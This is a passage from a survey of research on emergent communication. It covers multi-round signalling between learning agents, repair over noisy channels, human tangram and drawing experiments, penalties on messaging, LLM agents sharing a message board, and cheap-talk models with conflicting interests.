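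With 60 mammals, the receiver named the right one 86.0% of the time, averaged over six training runs. The right one was among its six best guesses 96.6% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Evtimova and colleagues trained a separate image classifier to measure how hard each mammal was to recognise. Conversations were longer for mammals the classifier recognised less well. Their average length ranged from about four to eight exchanges and had a correlation of −0.81 with the classifier's score. People playing twenty questions also need more questions for harder objects.

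The receiver's uncertainty fell as a conversation went on, and conversations tended to end once it had levelled off. In conversations about kangaroos, the receiver assigned less probability to similar animals, such as the wallaby, with each exchange. Longer conversations still ended in mistakes more often than short ones, presumably because the photographs were harder.

Evtimova and colleagues also suggest that the receiver's questions became more specific, because the entropy of its messages fell over the conversation while that of the sender's messages rose. The evidence for the receiver is weak, since its entropy changed very little, staying between about 21.98 and 22.06. If these figures are in natural units, as is usual in such software, the receiver's messages were also close to random throughout, because 32 fair coin tosses would have an entropy of 22.18.

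To check that the agents had learned to communicate, Evtimova and colleagues froze the sender at its random initial parameters and trained only the receiver. The receiver could still learn to interpret the sender's arbitrary responses to photographs, but it did much worse than when both agents learned. This control shows that the sender's learning matters, but it does not test whether several rounds of exchange help, because the frozen sender and the receiver also sent each other several messages.

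The experiments do not compare the conversation with a single message of the same total number of bits, which would isolate the effect of several rounds. Such a message would probably have been enough, since naming one mammal out of 60 takes about 5.9 bits and one 32-bit message has more than four billion possible values. The descriptions were the same in every game, so once trained, the sender could in principle allow for everything the receiver knew. By the rule for shared interests, one long message could then do everything the exchange does. The replies are useful here because the sender has no memory and gives the same answer to the same prompt, so it needs a different prompt to convey anything further.

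The clearest evidence that the agents combined several messages comes from a test in which Evtimova and colleagues varied the size of each message from 2 to 32 bits. Accuracy on familiar mammals hardly changed. A single 2-bit message has four possible values, and the receiver's six best guesses for each value could cover at most 4 × 6 = 24 of the 60 mammals, or 40%. The agents did much better than that, so they must have spread the information over several exchanges. Larger messages did help with ten mammals that the agents had not encountered before. With 32 bits, the correct mammal was among the receiver's seven best guesses up to 45% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

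Pitzer and Mihai (2026), in *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities*, repeated the design with sound in place of photographs. The sender heard a clip, and the receiver picked the matching picture from a set of candidates that changed from one conversation to the next. In a comparison version, both agents received sounds. One dataset paired each of six drawn shapes, such as a heart or a star, with its own kind of artificial sound wave. The other used photographs and recordings, such as a dog's bark. The table gives the highest accuracy for different message sizes; guessing would give about 17%.

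| Bits per message | Sound to image | Sound to sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 36% |
| 5 | 70% | 87% |
| 10 | 81% | 82% |
| 30 | 83% | 83% |
| 50 | 85% | 87% |

Pitzer and Mihai conclude that agents with different senses need longer messages. But the gap is large only at five bits, and the sound-to-sound scores fall and rise again by five points as messages grow, so smaller differences may be due to chance.

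The top row is more informative about the conversation itself. One bit can separate six classes into two groups, which allows 33% success, almost exactly what the agents achieved. They could use up to ten exchanges. Even a sender without a memory could have made its answer depend on whether the reply was 0 or 1, and those two bits would have identified four of the six classes, or 67%. The agents did not learn to use the extra rounds in this way, unlike Evtimova's agents with 2-bit messages.

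Pitzer and Mihai found that with larger messages, the first message already carried enough information for high accuracy, and they used only a single exchange when they studied what the bits meant. Flipping bits that were nearly always on or nearly always off lowered accuracy far more than flipping bits that varied. A bit's effect also depended on the other bits in the message. For sounds that stood for a heart, flipping the last bit reduced the receiver to guessing, even though that bit was also off for all the other shapes.

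Pitzer and Mihai did find one case where a reply seems to have helped. They paired a sender that had learned with an image receiver with a receiver that had learned with sounds, then trained the new pair a little further. After fifteen epochs, the sender succeeded 75.4% of the time with the sound receiver and 77.7% with its original partner. With the sound receiver, accuracy jumped right after the first exchange. Pitzer and Mihai suggest that this exchange let the sender recognise which partner it had. This fits the rule, since the sender cannot know the receiver's identity until the receiver has spoken. After a hundred epochs, the jump had disappeared.

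### Repairing a message that arrives damaged

Noise gives the receiver private information, because it knows which parts of a message arrived and the sender does not. Suppose that the sender has one word to convey and that the channel loses each transmission half the time. If the sender always sends the word three times, the receiver misses it ½ · ½ · ½ = ⅛ of the time. If the receiver can reliably answer "again", the sender can stop as soon as the word has arrived. With a limit of three attempts the failure rate is still ⅛, but the sender transmits the word only

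1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75

times on average. The reply saves effort here and does not make success any likelier. If the limit on attempts is higher, the pair can use the saving to fail less often.

Linguists call such fixes conversational repair. *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (Vital, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) distinguishes explicit repair, in which a listener asks something like "Is it the blue one?", from implicit repair, in which the speaker includes enough redundancy to make the question unnecessary, and studies the implicit kind. The sender saw a photograph and wrote ten symbols from an alphabet of twenty. In the noisy version of the game, the channel replaced each symbol with an "unknown" mark with a fixed probability. The receiver could see which symbols were missing but could not reply, and the sender learned only whether the receiver had picked the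 right photograph.

The table compares agents trained on a clean channel with agents trained on one that hid each symbol half the time. Both groups trained with 1,024 candidates.

| Training | Candidates at test | Nothing hidden | Each symbol hidden half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean channel | 1,024 | 99% | 11% |
| Noisy channel | 1,024 | 99% | 82% |
| Clean channel | 4,096 | 97% | 6% |
| Noisy channel | 4,096 | 97% | 68% |

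Training with noise did not hurt performance on a clean channel and greatly improved it on a noisy one. In another test, with 4,096 candidates, agents trained with noise scored roughly 75% with five symbols hidden, about the same as agents trained without noise scored with only one hidden. The noise-trained senders must therefore have spread the same information over several symbols.

The agents had plenty of room for redundancy in their messages. Ten symbols from an alphabet of twenty can carry 10 · log₂ 20 ≈ 43 bits, and singling out one photograph in 4,096 takes only 12. In about 95% of messages, the symbols the channel left visible still had at least as many combinations as there were candidates, so a better code could probably have scored well above 68%. When agents trained with only 16 candidates, redundancy lowered their accuracy on a clean channel. With 1,024 candidates at test, those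 trained with noise succeeded 55% of the time and those trained without it 67%.

Vital and colleagues mention an earlier game with a form of explicit repair, in which the listener sent one bit back after every symbol. They object that one bit conveys little and that interrupting after each symbol is unlike taking turns in a conversation. They propose, as future work, agents that can choose between redundancy and a follow-up question, depending on how likely the listener is to succeed and how much effort another round would take.

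### People who can answer back

A message can arrive intact and still fail if the players have not yet settled what it means. The receiver then knows how it has understood the message, but the sender does not. The psychologist Simon Garrod and his colleagues studied this with drawings in *Foundations of representation* (2007). As in Pictionary, one person drew an item and a partner tried to pick it out of a list, and the rules forbade speech and letters. In the basic procedure, as Sulik (2018) describes it in *Cognitive mechanisms for inferring the meaning of novel signals during symbolisation*, pairs went through the same easily confused items six times and swapped roles after each round. The list included places, people, kinds of film, household objects and abstract words such as "poverty".

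A drawing, unlike the messages in Lewis's game, can resemble what it stands for, so the players had some way to communicate from the start. Their signs became more arbitrary as they played. In a later experiment of the same kind, one pair first drew "museum" as a dinosaur in an exhibition space with two visitors. By the sixth game, they could convey it by drawing only the dinosaur's spine.

Garrod's lecture slides *Interaction and communication* describe a drawing experiment with four conditions. Some people drew for an imaginary audience, and others drew for a partner who could respond. In the other two conditions both partners drew, either apart or in each other's presence. Garrod measured a drawing's complexity as the square of its perimeter divided by the area of the ink. Over six rounds, drawings became simpler and partners' drawings grew more alike when the players could interact. Drawings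 became more complex when people drew without feedback, so repetition alone does not explain the simplification. Outsiders who saw the finished drawings were worse at identifying them than the players were. Garrod and his colleagues concluded that information had moved from the drawing into the players' memory of how they had used it.

Fay, Walker and colleagues (2018), in *How to Create Shared Symbols*, pointed out a flaw in this comparison. People who interacted both drew and interpreted, while people without a partner did only one of these and may also have paid less attention. Fay and colleagues therefore had fifteen pairs play six games normally, then replayed their drawings, stroke by stroke, to thirty other people who believed they were playing with a live partner. These people drew and interpreted as often as the real players, but their drawings could not influence their supposed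 partner. Half of them saw the partner's drawings first and could copy the signs. The other half drew first, then watched drawings by someone who had never seen theirs and probably used different signs.

The drawings of people who could copy became simpler, more successful and more like their partner's, so observation and a preference for simplicity account for part of the effect. Those who drew first lost these benefits. Real pairs did best on all three measures. In a second experiment that separated two parts of interaction, adopting a partner's signs mainly improved success, while feedback during the drawing mainly made the signs simpler. Consistent with this, the guessing partner in real pairs added something to the drawing on 23% of trials in the first game and only 5% in the sixth.

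Sulik studied how guessers interpret signs as the signs change. To guess Harrison Ford from a man with a hat and a whip, someone has to work out that Ford's role as Indiana Jones is the relevant fact. Guessers rated how strongly each answer had come to them as a sudden insight, and their ratings were higher in early rounds than in later ones. The sign's familiarity predicted this change, but its resemblance to its subject did not. Early on, then, a guesser has many possible readings to sort through and a reply can rule some out, whereas later the guesser only has to recognise a sign they have seen before.

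The pattern also appears in words. Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) had people describe tangrams, abstract figures made of geometric pieces, to a partner. One speaker began with a long description of someone ice skating with two arms out in front, and the sixth time said only "the ice skater". Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, repeated the task online with 83 pairs, who typed in a chat box. Each of the twelve tangrams was the target six times. The director described the target, the matcher clicked on a figure, and both then saw whether the choice was right. Either could write at any time.

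The share of matchers who sent at least one message fell from 75% in the first pass through the twelve figures to 4% in the last. About half of their messages contained a question mark, and others repeated the director's label or suggested another. Matchers who wrote something in the first pass chose wrongly 20% of the time and silent ones 23%, a difference that could easily be chance. Asking may still have helped if matchers asked mostly about the hardest figures. Every pair could chat, so the experiment has no comparison group without replies. Hawkins and colleagues cite older experiments by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer, in which descriptions shortened less when speakers had less evidence that the listener had understood.

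Directors also shortened their next description of a figure more after a correct choice by the matcher than after a mistake. The description of the next figure did not show this effect, so directors seem to have kept track of which labels had worked. They usually cut whole phrases and kept nouns, and they tended to keep words they had used for only one figure. The most distinctive word in a first description was still in the last one 24% to 31% of the time, compared with 3% to 7% for a word picked at random. Different pairs settled on different labels for the same figure and then kept them, as Lewis's account of convention predicts.

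In this task, exchanging several messages about one stimulus and playing repeatedly both help a pair understand each other, but at different times. Before the pair has a shared code, replies reveal misunderstandings immediately. Once the pair has played enough rounds to agree on labels, one short message is enough, and the matcher stops replying. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) models the task with a speaker model and a listener model that see the same set of images. Both also see every earlier target, description and guess, but the listener cannot reply, so the speaker can detect a misunderstanding only from a wrong guess and correct it only the next time that image comes up.

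When the task itself is too large for one message, a conversation continues to be useful even with a familiar language. In the game that Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, designed, a person and a language model that can process images both see the same ten tangrams, and the person has to get the model to select three, four or five of them. This allows

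120 + 210 + 252 = 582

possible answers, where an ordinary referential game with ten candidates has ten. The person sees each selection that the model makes and can correct it, with at most twenty turns per game.

The corrections also served as training data. After each batch of about 330 games, Chen and colleagues asked the original version of the model to judge from the person's next message whether each selection was good. A comment such as "good", or moving on to the next figure, counted as approval, and a request to undo the selection counted as disapproval. They then trained the playing model on the selections judged good. Over six rounds of play, with training after each, its success rate rose from 31% to 82%, without anyone labelling the right answers. The original model could judge the feedback although it was poor at the game, because recognising that someone is displeased is much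 easier than working out which of ten abstract figures looks like a bat.

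## When do agents choose to send a message at all?

Matchers in the tangram task almost stopped writing once they had settled on labels with their partners. The basic signalling game doesn't include this choice, because the sender sends a message in every round and no message reduces anyone's payoff. The game can therefore explain what messages come to mean, but not when agents choose to send them. A model of that choice needs an option to stay silent and a payoff penalty for sending a message.

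### Silence as a message

In this example, the red circle comes up 90% of the time and the blue square 10%. The sender may send a message or say nothing. Both players earn 1 when the receiver hands over the right shape, and both lose c whenever the sender sends a message. The receiver knows when a round is taking place, so it can notice that no message came. The table shows the average payoff for four codes, assuming the receiver always makes its best reply.

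| When the sender speaks | Success | Payoff | c = 0.05 | c = 0.5 | c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For both shapes, with different messages | 100% | 1 − c | 0.95 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Only for the blue square | 100% | 1 − 0.1c | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Only for the red circle | 100% | 1 − 0.9c | 0.955 | 0.55 | −0.35 |
| Never | 90% | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

When sending a message reduces the payoff by any amount between 0 and 1, the sender does best by naming only the rare shape. Silence then means "red circle" and gives the receiver log₂ (1 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits of information, while the message gives log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. This follows the same logic as giving short names to common things, with silence as the shortest possible name.

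If w is the probability of the common shape, naming only the rare one beats never speaking when

1 − (1 − w) · c > w, that is, when c < 1

Whether a rare state is worth naming doesn't depend on how rare it is, because a rarer state makes the message less useful on average but also less frequent. If each message subtracts c from the payoff and c exceeds 1, no code does better than silence. Let w be the best success rate possible without messages, and suppose the sender speaks in a share f of all rounds. The receiver does the same thing in every silent round, so those rounds contribute at most w to the success rate. The other rounds contribute at most f, so the payoff is at most w + f − cf, which is below w when c exceeds 1, unless f is zero. If getting the rare state right is worth v instead of 1, the limit on c for naming it becomes v, so an alarm call can be worth making even when c is too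 high for ordinary messages.

The strategies in the third row of the table are also a strict equilibrium whenever sending a message subtracts less than 1 from the payoff. If the receiver takes silence to mean "blue square", the sender does best to announce every red circle, and neither player gains by changing strategy alone. When each message subtracts 0.5, the players earn 0.55, well below the 0.9 they would earn without any means of communication.

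In more general models, agents act and communicate over many steps, and a penalty for communicating is subtracted from their reward at each step. Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, use this objective and let agents choose which of their past observations to share. They show that finding the best strategy is computationally intractable in general, so researchers mostly let agents learn when to send messages and then observe what they do.

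### A charge per message or a lost move

Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues (2022), in *Over-communicate no more*, compared two ways of discouraging communication. A receiver walked through a maze on a small grid, while a sender outside the maze saw all of it, including the goal. In the main maze, a corridor led to a junction whose arms each led to another junction, and the goal lay in one of the four corners, nine moves from the start. Both players received a reward of 1 if the receiver arrived within 100 steps, and each extra step reduced that reward by 1%. The sender had five symbols, including a null symbol that stood for silence. At each step the receiver moved in one of four directions or stayed still.

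The players trained under three regimes:

- With free messages, the sender sent a symbol at every step and paid nothing.
- With a penalty, the sender again sent a symbol at every step, but each symbol other than the null one cost it 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. In a gentler version the penalty started at zero and rose in stages, normally after the pair had become good at the task.
- With a lost move, the receiver got a message only if it had stayed in place on the previous step, so it had to give up a move to ask.

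Kalinowska and colleagues also varied whether the receiver saw the three squares in front of it or nothing, and whether it had a memory of earlier steps.

They used three measures. Task success is the average reward. Path quality is nine times the average of the reward divided by the number of steps, which equals 1 if the receiver always takes the shortest route. Sparsity is the average of −log m, where m is the number of non-null messages in an episode. One message gives a sparsity of 0, two give about −0.7 and nine give about −2.2. (An entirely silent episode has no finite score.)

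By their count, a receiver that can neither see nor remember needs nine messages, one for each move. A receiver that can see needs two, one at each junction, and a receiver with a memory needs only one, because a single symbol can identify the corner. These counts assume that the null symbol carries no information. Since messages are penalised, a sender could do better by using silence at a junction to mean "left" and sending a message only for "right". It would then send one message per maze on average instead of two.

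When messages carried no penalty, the pairs of agents learned to reach the goal but kept sending messages at every step. With a fixed penalty, very few pairs learned to solve the maze reliably, though those that did sent fewer messages. Raising the penalty in stages restored success, but those pairs sent only slightly fewer messages than pairs with no penalty. Once pairs had a code that worked, they seemed unlikely to change it.

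When asking for a message meant giving up a move, pairs succeeded with few messages. Receivers without a memory asked roughly 2.06 times per episode when they could see and 9.76 times when they could not, close to the optimal two and nine. Receivers with a memory could have asked at any point in the same maze, but they asked mostly at the junctions, where they could use the answer at once. Kalinowska and colleagues also tested two harder mazes, one with dead ends and one with 32 possible goals, but only with receivers that had both sight and a memory. There too, the pairs that had to give up a move exchanged the fewest messages, though in some mazes they took slightly longer routes.

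The difference comes from when the agents lose reward, not from how much they lose. Asking a question delays the goal by one step, which lowers the reward's value from 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.914 to 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904. That loss of about 0.009 is slightly less than the smallest penalty. Kalinowska and colleagues found that senders under a fixed penalty sent few non-null messages early in training, which left the pair little chance to explore a common code. By a rough calculation, a sender that picked its symbols at random would be penalised at four steps out of five. With a penalty of 0.05, it would lose about 2.5 after discounting over a full episode of 100 steps, while the reward can never exceed 1. Such a sender learns to stay silent before its messages have become useful. Waiting only delays the reward, so a receiver that has not yet learned to reach the goal loses almost nothing by asking.

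The lost move also changed who decided when to communicate. Under the penalty, the sender chose when to speak. Under the lost move, the receiver chose when to listen, and because the sender could not stay silent, there was always a message to learn from. The experiment does not separate the effect of this change from the effect of changing what agents gave up to communicate.

### Why it is hard to begin

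Agents often fail to start communicating even when sending a message carries no penalty. In the smallest game, the gain from communicating is proportional to (p − q)(x − y), where p − q is how much the message depends on the shape and x − y is how much the act depends on the message. Neither player therefore gains anything until the other has begun.

One might expect any small slip to set things going, since a sender that leaks a little information gives the receiver something to learn from. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this fails when the receiver has a single best act without communication. Take the 90 to 10 game again, and suppose that the sender happens to send m₁ for 70% of blue squares and 30% of red circles. On getting m₁, the receiver should put the probability of a blue square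 at

0.1 · 0.7 ÷ (0.1 · 0.7 + 0.9 · 0.3) ≈ 21%

The receiver should therefore still hand over a red circle. It should act on the message only if the sender is more than nine times as likely to send it for a blue square as for a red circle. Learning algorithms often reward random behaviour to keep agents exploring, which pushes the sender back towards sending messages at random.

When sending a message reduces the sender's payoff, getting communication started is still a problem, but a different one. Senders who get no response stop sending. Receivers who never get a message have the same payoff whether or not they would respond to one by choosing a blue square, so in an evolving population that response can spread by drift. The first sender to signal a blue square then gets a higher payoff. This doesn't help an individual learner, which gets no feedback on responses it never uses.

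### Signalling without listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening if some message from another agent changes its behaviour, compared with getting no message. In the smallest game, positive signalling means that p − q is not zero, and positive listening means that x − y is not zero.

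Lowe and colleagues found a case where an agent signals even though nobody listens. Two neural networks played simple games in which each chose one of two, four or eight acts and the payoffs changed at random every round. Both saw the payoffs, and they exchanged free messages before acting. Unlike in Lewis's game, the players' interests overlapped only in part. One agent seemed to announce its next act, since the mutual information between its messages and its own acts was 0.20 with two acts, 0.51 with four and 0.54 with eight.

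Then Lowe and colleagues replaced every message with a random one before delivery, so that talking could not help. The figures barely changed, at 0.20, 0.49 and 0.60. The apparent announcements came from the design of the networks. Each agent used the same internal layers to choose its act and its message, and those layers sorted situations by the act to be taken, so even an untrained message output tended to vary with the act. When the agents used separate networks for acts and messages, the figures fell to 0.03, 0.12 and 0.02.

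Lowe and colleagues proposed a direct measure of listening called the causal influence of communication. The experimenter gives the receiver each possible message in turn, keeping the rest of the situation fixed, and records how much its choice of act changes. Keeping the situation fixed matters because averaging over games can hide listening. For example, if a receiver responds to "left" by going left in half of the games and right in the other half, the average would show no link between message and act, even though the receiver is listening. In the experiment with random payoffs, the influence was within 2% of its minimum in 89% of test games with two acts and in 99.9% of those with eight.

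### Rewarding the first steps

Eccles and colleagues turned these ideas from measurements into training goals. Their signalling bonus rewards a sender for using all its messages about equally often overall while being fairly predictable in any given situation. Simply maximising the mutual information between message and situation worked badly, so they set a target for how random the sender should be in each situation, typically half the maximum. Their listening bonus rewards the receiver for the distance between what it does with the messages and what it would do without them:

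Σ |π(a | situation, messages) − π(a | situation)|

where π is the probability of act a and the sum runs over all acts. In the smallest game, if the sender uses both messages equally often, this bonus is |x − y|. It pays the receiver to react to messages without saying how, so it favours neither signalling system. But once x and y differ, the sender gains by making its messages informative, and the ordinary payoff can do the rest.

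In the first test, a sender and a receiver each saw a picture of a handwritten digit. The sender sent one of twenty messages, and the receiver had to name the sum of the two digits. Without communication, the receiver could be right only 10% of the time. In the second test, Treasure Hunt, one agent could find treasure at the bottom of a set of tunnels but never reach it, and the other could reach it but not see far. They exchanged symbols at each of 500 steps. The table gives the share of fifty runs in which the pair exceeded the researchers' threshold for successful communication.

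| Bonus | Sum of digits | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% |
| Listening | 88% | 64% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

In the digit game, Eccles and colleagues also tracked how much each player could gain from the channel at each stage of training. The receiver's possible gain rose first with the signalling bonus, and the sender's rose first with the listening bonus, as the account of mutual waiting predicts. They found no benefit from rewarding the sender for influencing the receiver, which a sender can do without telling it anything about the digit.

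The digit game also suggests that a strong fallback is only part of the difficulty. A receiver that knows its own digit has ten nearly equally good guesses, so even a slight hint should have helped, yet communication did not emerge in any of the fifty runs without a bonus.

The bonuses get agents to start using a code, but they don't ensure that it is a good one. In Treasure Hunt, a typical run with both bonuses still ended with a sender that watched only the rightmost tunnel. One of its symbols meant treasure there about 75% of the time, and the other agent had to search the remaining tunnels alone.

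A more direct way to break the deadlock is to supply one competent player. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (Chauhan and Bera, September 2026) did this with simulated robots. In each of three tasks, one robot knew which of four values a hidden variable had, and the other had to act on it. In the first, a drone saw where the goal was and a ground vehicle had to drive there. In the second, two robot arms moved a bar to a target that one of them could not see. In the third, two humanoid robots carried an object by fixed handles, so each could feel where the other was going. The channel carried two bits per decision, enough to name the value. An engineered sender named it, while a learned sender had to work out a code with its receiver. The table gives average success over 25 runs each.

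| Channel | Drone and vehicle | Two arms | Two humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 49.4% | 99.9% |
| Learned | 98.3% | 56.2% | 100% |
| Learned, starting from a trained receiver | – | 85.7% | – |
| Engineered | 99.9% | 93.6% | 100% |

The humanoids had no use for messages, and the drone and vehicle learned to use them without help. With the two arms, the learned channel was not reliably better than silence (p = 0.40), although two bits were enough when the sender was engineered. Chauhan and Bera then took the receiver from a finished engineered run and paired it with a sender that had never learned to send anything. Success rose to 85.7%, and the remaining gap to the engineered channel was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The agents could therefore maintain a good code over the channel, but they rarely found one from scratch.

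The size of the gain is harder to interpret, because both robots also inherited their motor skills from the engineered run and trained for twice as many steps in all. Chauhan and Bera acknowledge that both advantages inflate the gain. Isolating the effect of having a listener would require a run that passed on only the motor skills. Chauhan and Bera also tested the bonuses of Eccles and colleagues, but only with the drone and vehicle, where learners succeeded without them. In that setting the bonuses gave 93.1%, slightly less than the ordinary learned channel.

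### Heeding messages only when they help

Agents may also use a channel sparingly when there is no penalty for sending messages. In *Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments*, Wolff, Mayer and colleagues (2024) studied a version of Pong with two players and two balls. Neither player could see the other, so they had to work out who would take which ball. In a second game, Collectors, two players gathered targets before a countdown ran out. The players sent messages at every step, without penalty, and did much better than players without a channel. In Pong, the reward levelled off at about 25 without messages and passed 100 with them.

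For each step, Wolff and colleagues measured how much a different message would change the receiver's choice of act. This influence came in short spikes, mostly when the players needed to coordinate. The researchers then replaced messages with noise, either at the steps where messages had influence or at the others. The table shows the average number of steps the players survived when each message was a single symbol.

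| Messages replaced with noise | Pong | Collectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 844 | 231 |
| Only where they had little influence | 803 | 256 |
| Only where they had influence | 444 | 47 |
| All | 460 | 47 |

Noise at the low-influence steps was almost bound to do little harm, because the researchers chose steps where the messages barely affected the receiver. It is more informative that such steps were common and that the other steps accounted for nearly all of the channel's value. Wolff and colleagues conclude that the agents communicated only when necessary, but their test concerns the receivers. The receivers came to rely on messages at only some steps, while the senders never stopped sending them, and a message that the receiver ignored may still have been informative.

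### Language models with a message board

Agents built on language models do not have to invent a code, so the question of when they speak can be studied on its own. Many systems let them talk freely, which uses computing time on messages of little value. In *Cost-Effective Communication*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make agents bid for the right to speak. A trained network estimates how much each candidate message would help the team. The bid is this estimate compared with the round's average and divided by the message's length. An agent stays silent if its bid would be zero or less. Some of this silence is built into the rule, because a message of below-average value never gets a bid, however useful it is.

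In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (November 2026), Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues studied what models do when nobody asks them to communicate. The agents already share a language, none has a fixed role as sender or receiver, and each is scored on its own work, so the test is not a signalling game. Five copies of one model each had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions, and each copy could test only eight inputs per function. All five had the same functions but were not told so. Their instructions mentioned a shared message board but gave no reason to use it. Posting did not use up any tests, but it took one of the agent's 160 responses. The table gives the average number of posts per group over ten runs for each of 13 models.

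| Posts per group | Models |
|---|---|
| 0 | GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 1.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| 4.6 to 8.2 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Fable 5.1, Grok 4.7, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 27.7 to 35.4 | GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra |

Models that did better when working alone tended to post more, but ability does not fully explain how often they posted. Argon scored only slightly higher alone than Fable but posted about six times as often.

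For five of the models, Eichhorn and colleagues also varied how many tests each agent had and how many functions the agents shared. Luna never posted, and the other four posted more, on average, when the agents had functions in common. With sixteen tests per function, Sol's agents posted about equally often before they first read a peer's message, whether they shared all their functions (3.6 times per group) or none (3.4 times). After that first reading, they posted 31.8 times when they shared all their functions and 7.7 times when they shared none. They tried the board in both cases, but used it much more after finding that their peers' messages concerned their own problem.

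Having few tests affected the models differently. Terra and Fable posted more when tests were scarce, as expected if agents turn to others when they cannot find out enough alone. Sol and Astra posted most with eight or sixteen tests and less with four or thirty-two. With thirty-two, one Sol agent reasoned that its own tests would probably be enough. With four, Sol and Astra agents tended to ask for general advice and seldom noticed that they shared functions, so the exchanges soon ended. Fable agents usually checked the board, found it empty, solved their problems alone and posted a summary at the end. When they shared all their functions and had sixteen or thirty-two tests, no other agent read any of those summaries.

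## How much can several rounds of talk convey when interests conflict?

When two players want the same outcome and only the sender has private information, one long message can achieve everything that a conversation can. This rule fails when their interests differ, because the sender may withhold what it knows or lie about it. Crawford and Sobel published the standard model of this case in 1982.

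Suppose a department head knows how much money a project needs, and a finance officer decides how much to grant. The need s is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The officer, who is the receiver, grants an amount a and loses (a − s)². The head loses (a − s − b)², so the head always wants b more than the project needs. Economists call b the bias. The head's messages are cheap talk, so the officer can't check them.

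Complete honesty is not an equilibrium here. If the officer believed every figure, the head would add b to it. If the officer then subtracted b, the head would add 2b, and so on. Vague statements are more credible, since a head who can only say "low" or "high" has to exaggerate by a lot or not at all. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the sender divides the range of states into intervals and in effect reports only which one contains the true state.

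### How many words can carry information

Take two neighbouring intervals that meet at a cut point t, the lower one of length d and the upper one of length d′. An officer who hears which interval contains the need does best to grant its midpoint, which is t − d/2 or t + d′/2. A head whose project needs exactly t must like the two grants equally, or heads just to one side of t would switch to the other message. The head's favourite grant, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between the midpoints:

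t + b = t + (d′ − d)/4, so d′ = d + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length d, they fill the range from 0 to 1 when

N · d + 2N(N − 1) · b = 1

Since d has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.

With b = 1/20, this expression is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so three is the limit. The intervals have lengths 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, so the cut points are 0.133 and 0.467, and the officer grants 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. However many words the two have, every word leads to one of these three grants. The message conveys about 1.4 bits. Low needs get more precise descriptions, because a head who wants more money is easier to believe when asking for little. Two intervals require b to be below 1/4, and with a larger bias a single message conveys nothing.

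The head's temptation to exaggerate hurts both players. At b = 1/20 the officer's average loss is 0.0159, compared with 0.0833 when there is no message. The head's average loss is always b² more than the officer's, which makes it 0.0184 here. A head who could be bound to tell the truth would lose only b² = 0.0025.

Equilibria with one or two intervals also exist at this bias. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course, describes an argument for expecting the most informative equilibrium. Since heads are known to exaggerate, an officer should believe one who admits to needing nothing. With two intervals, a head who needs nothing wants 0.05 but gets 0.2, and would rather admit to needing nothing and get 0. With three intervals, the same head gets 0.067 and has no reason to admit it. Only the three-interval equilibrium passes this test.

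The limit on words also depends on the state varying continuously. Wolitzky gives an example with four possible states, 0, ¼, ½ and ¾. If the bias is 3/16, a sender in state 0 lies, because the act meant for state ¼ is only 1/16 from the act it wants, while the act meant for state 0 is 3/16 away. If the bias is below 1/8, the act for the true state is always closer to what the sender wants than the act for any other state, so the sender can report all four states truthfully. A slight conflict of interest may therefore do no harm when there are only a few possible states.

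### What a longer conversation adds

In *Long Cheap Talk*, Aumann and Hart (2003) characterised what two players can achieve by talking for as long as they like. They found that a long conversation can achieve more than one message, even if only one side has private information. The officer in the example knows nothing that the head doesn't, but can still contribute by helping to produce a random number.

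Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *The art of conversation*, applied the idea to Crawford and Sobel's model. Wolitzky works through a case with b = 1/10, where the best single message has one cut point, at 0.3. The conversation goes as follows:

1. The head says whether the need is below or above 0.2. If it is below, the officer grants 0.1 and the conversation ends.
2. If it is above, both players name a whole number from 0 to 8 at the same moment. They add the numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 9. If the remainder is between 0 and 4, which has a probability of 5/9, they go on. Otherwise they stop, and the officer grants 0.6.
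3. If they go on, the head says whether the need is below or above 0.4, and the officer grants 0.3 or 0.7.

Game theorists call the second step a jointly controlled lottery. As long as one player picks a number at random, all nine remainders are equally likely whatever the other does, so neither can bias the result. Leaving the draw to one of them would not work, because an officer who has heard "above" always wants to hear more, and a head whose project needs 0.5 would rather stop and take the 0.6.

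The probability comes from a head whose project needs exactly 0.2 and who therefore wants 0.3. Saying "below" brings 0.1, a loss of 0.04. Saying "above" brings exactly 0.3 if the talk goes on and 0.6 if it stops, a loss of 0.09. The two choices are equally good when

4/9 × 0.09 = 0.04

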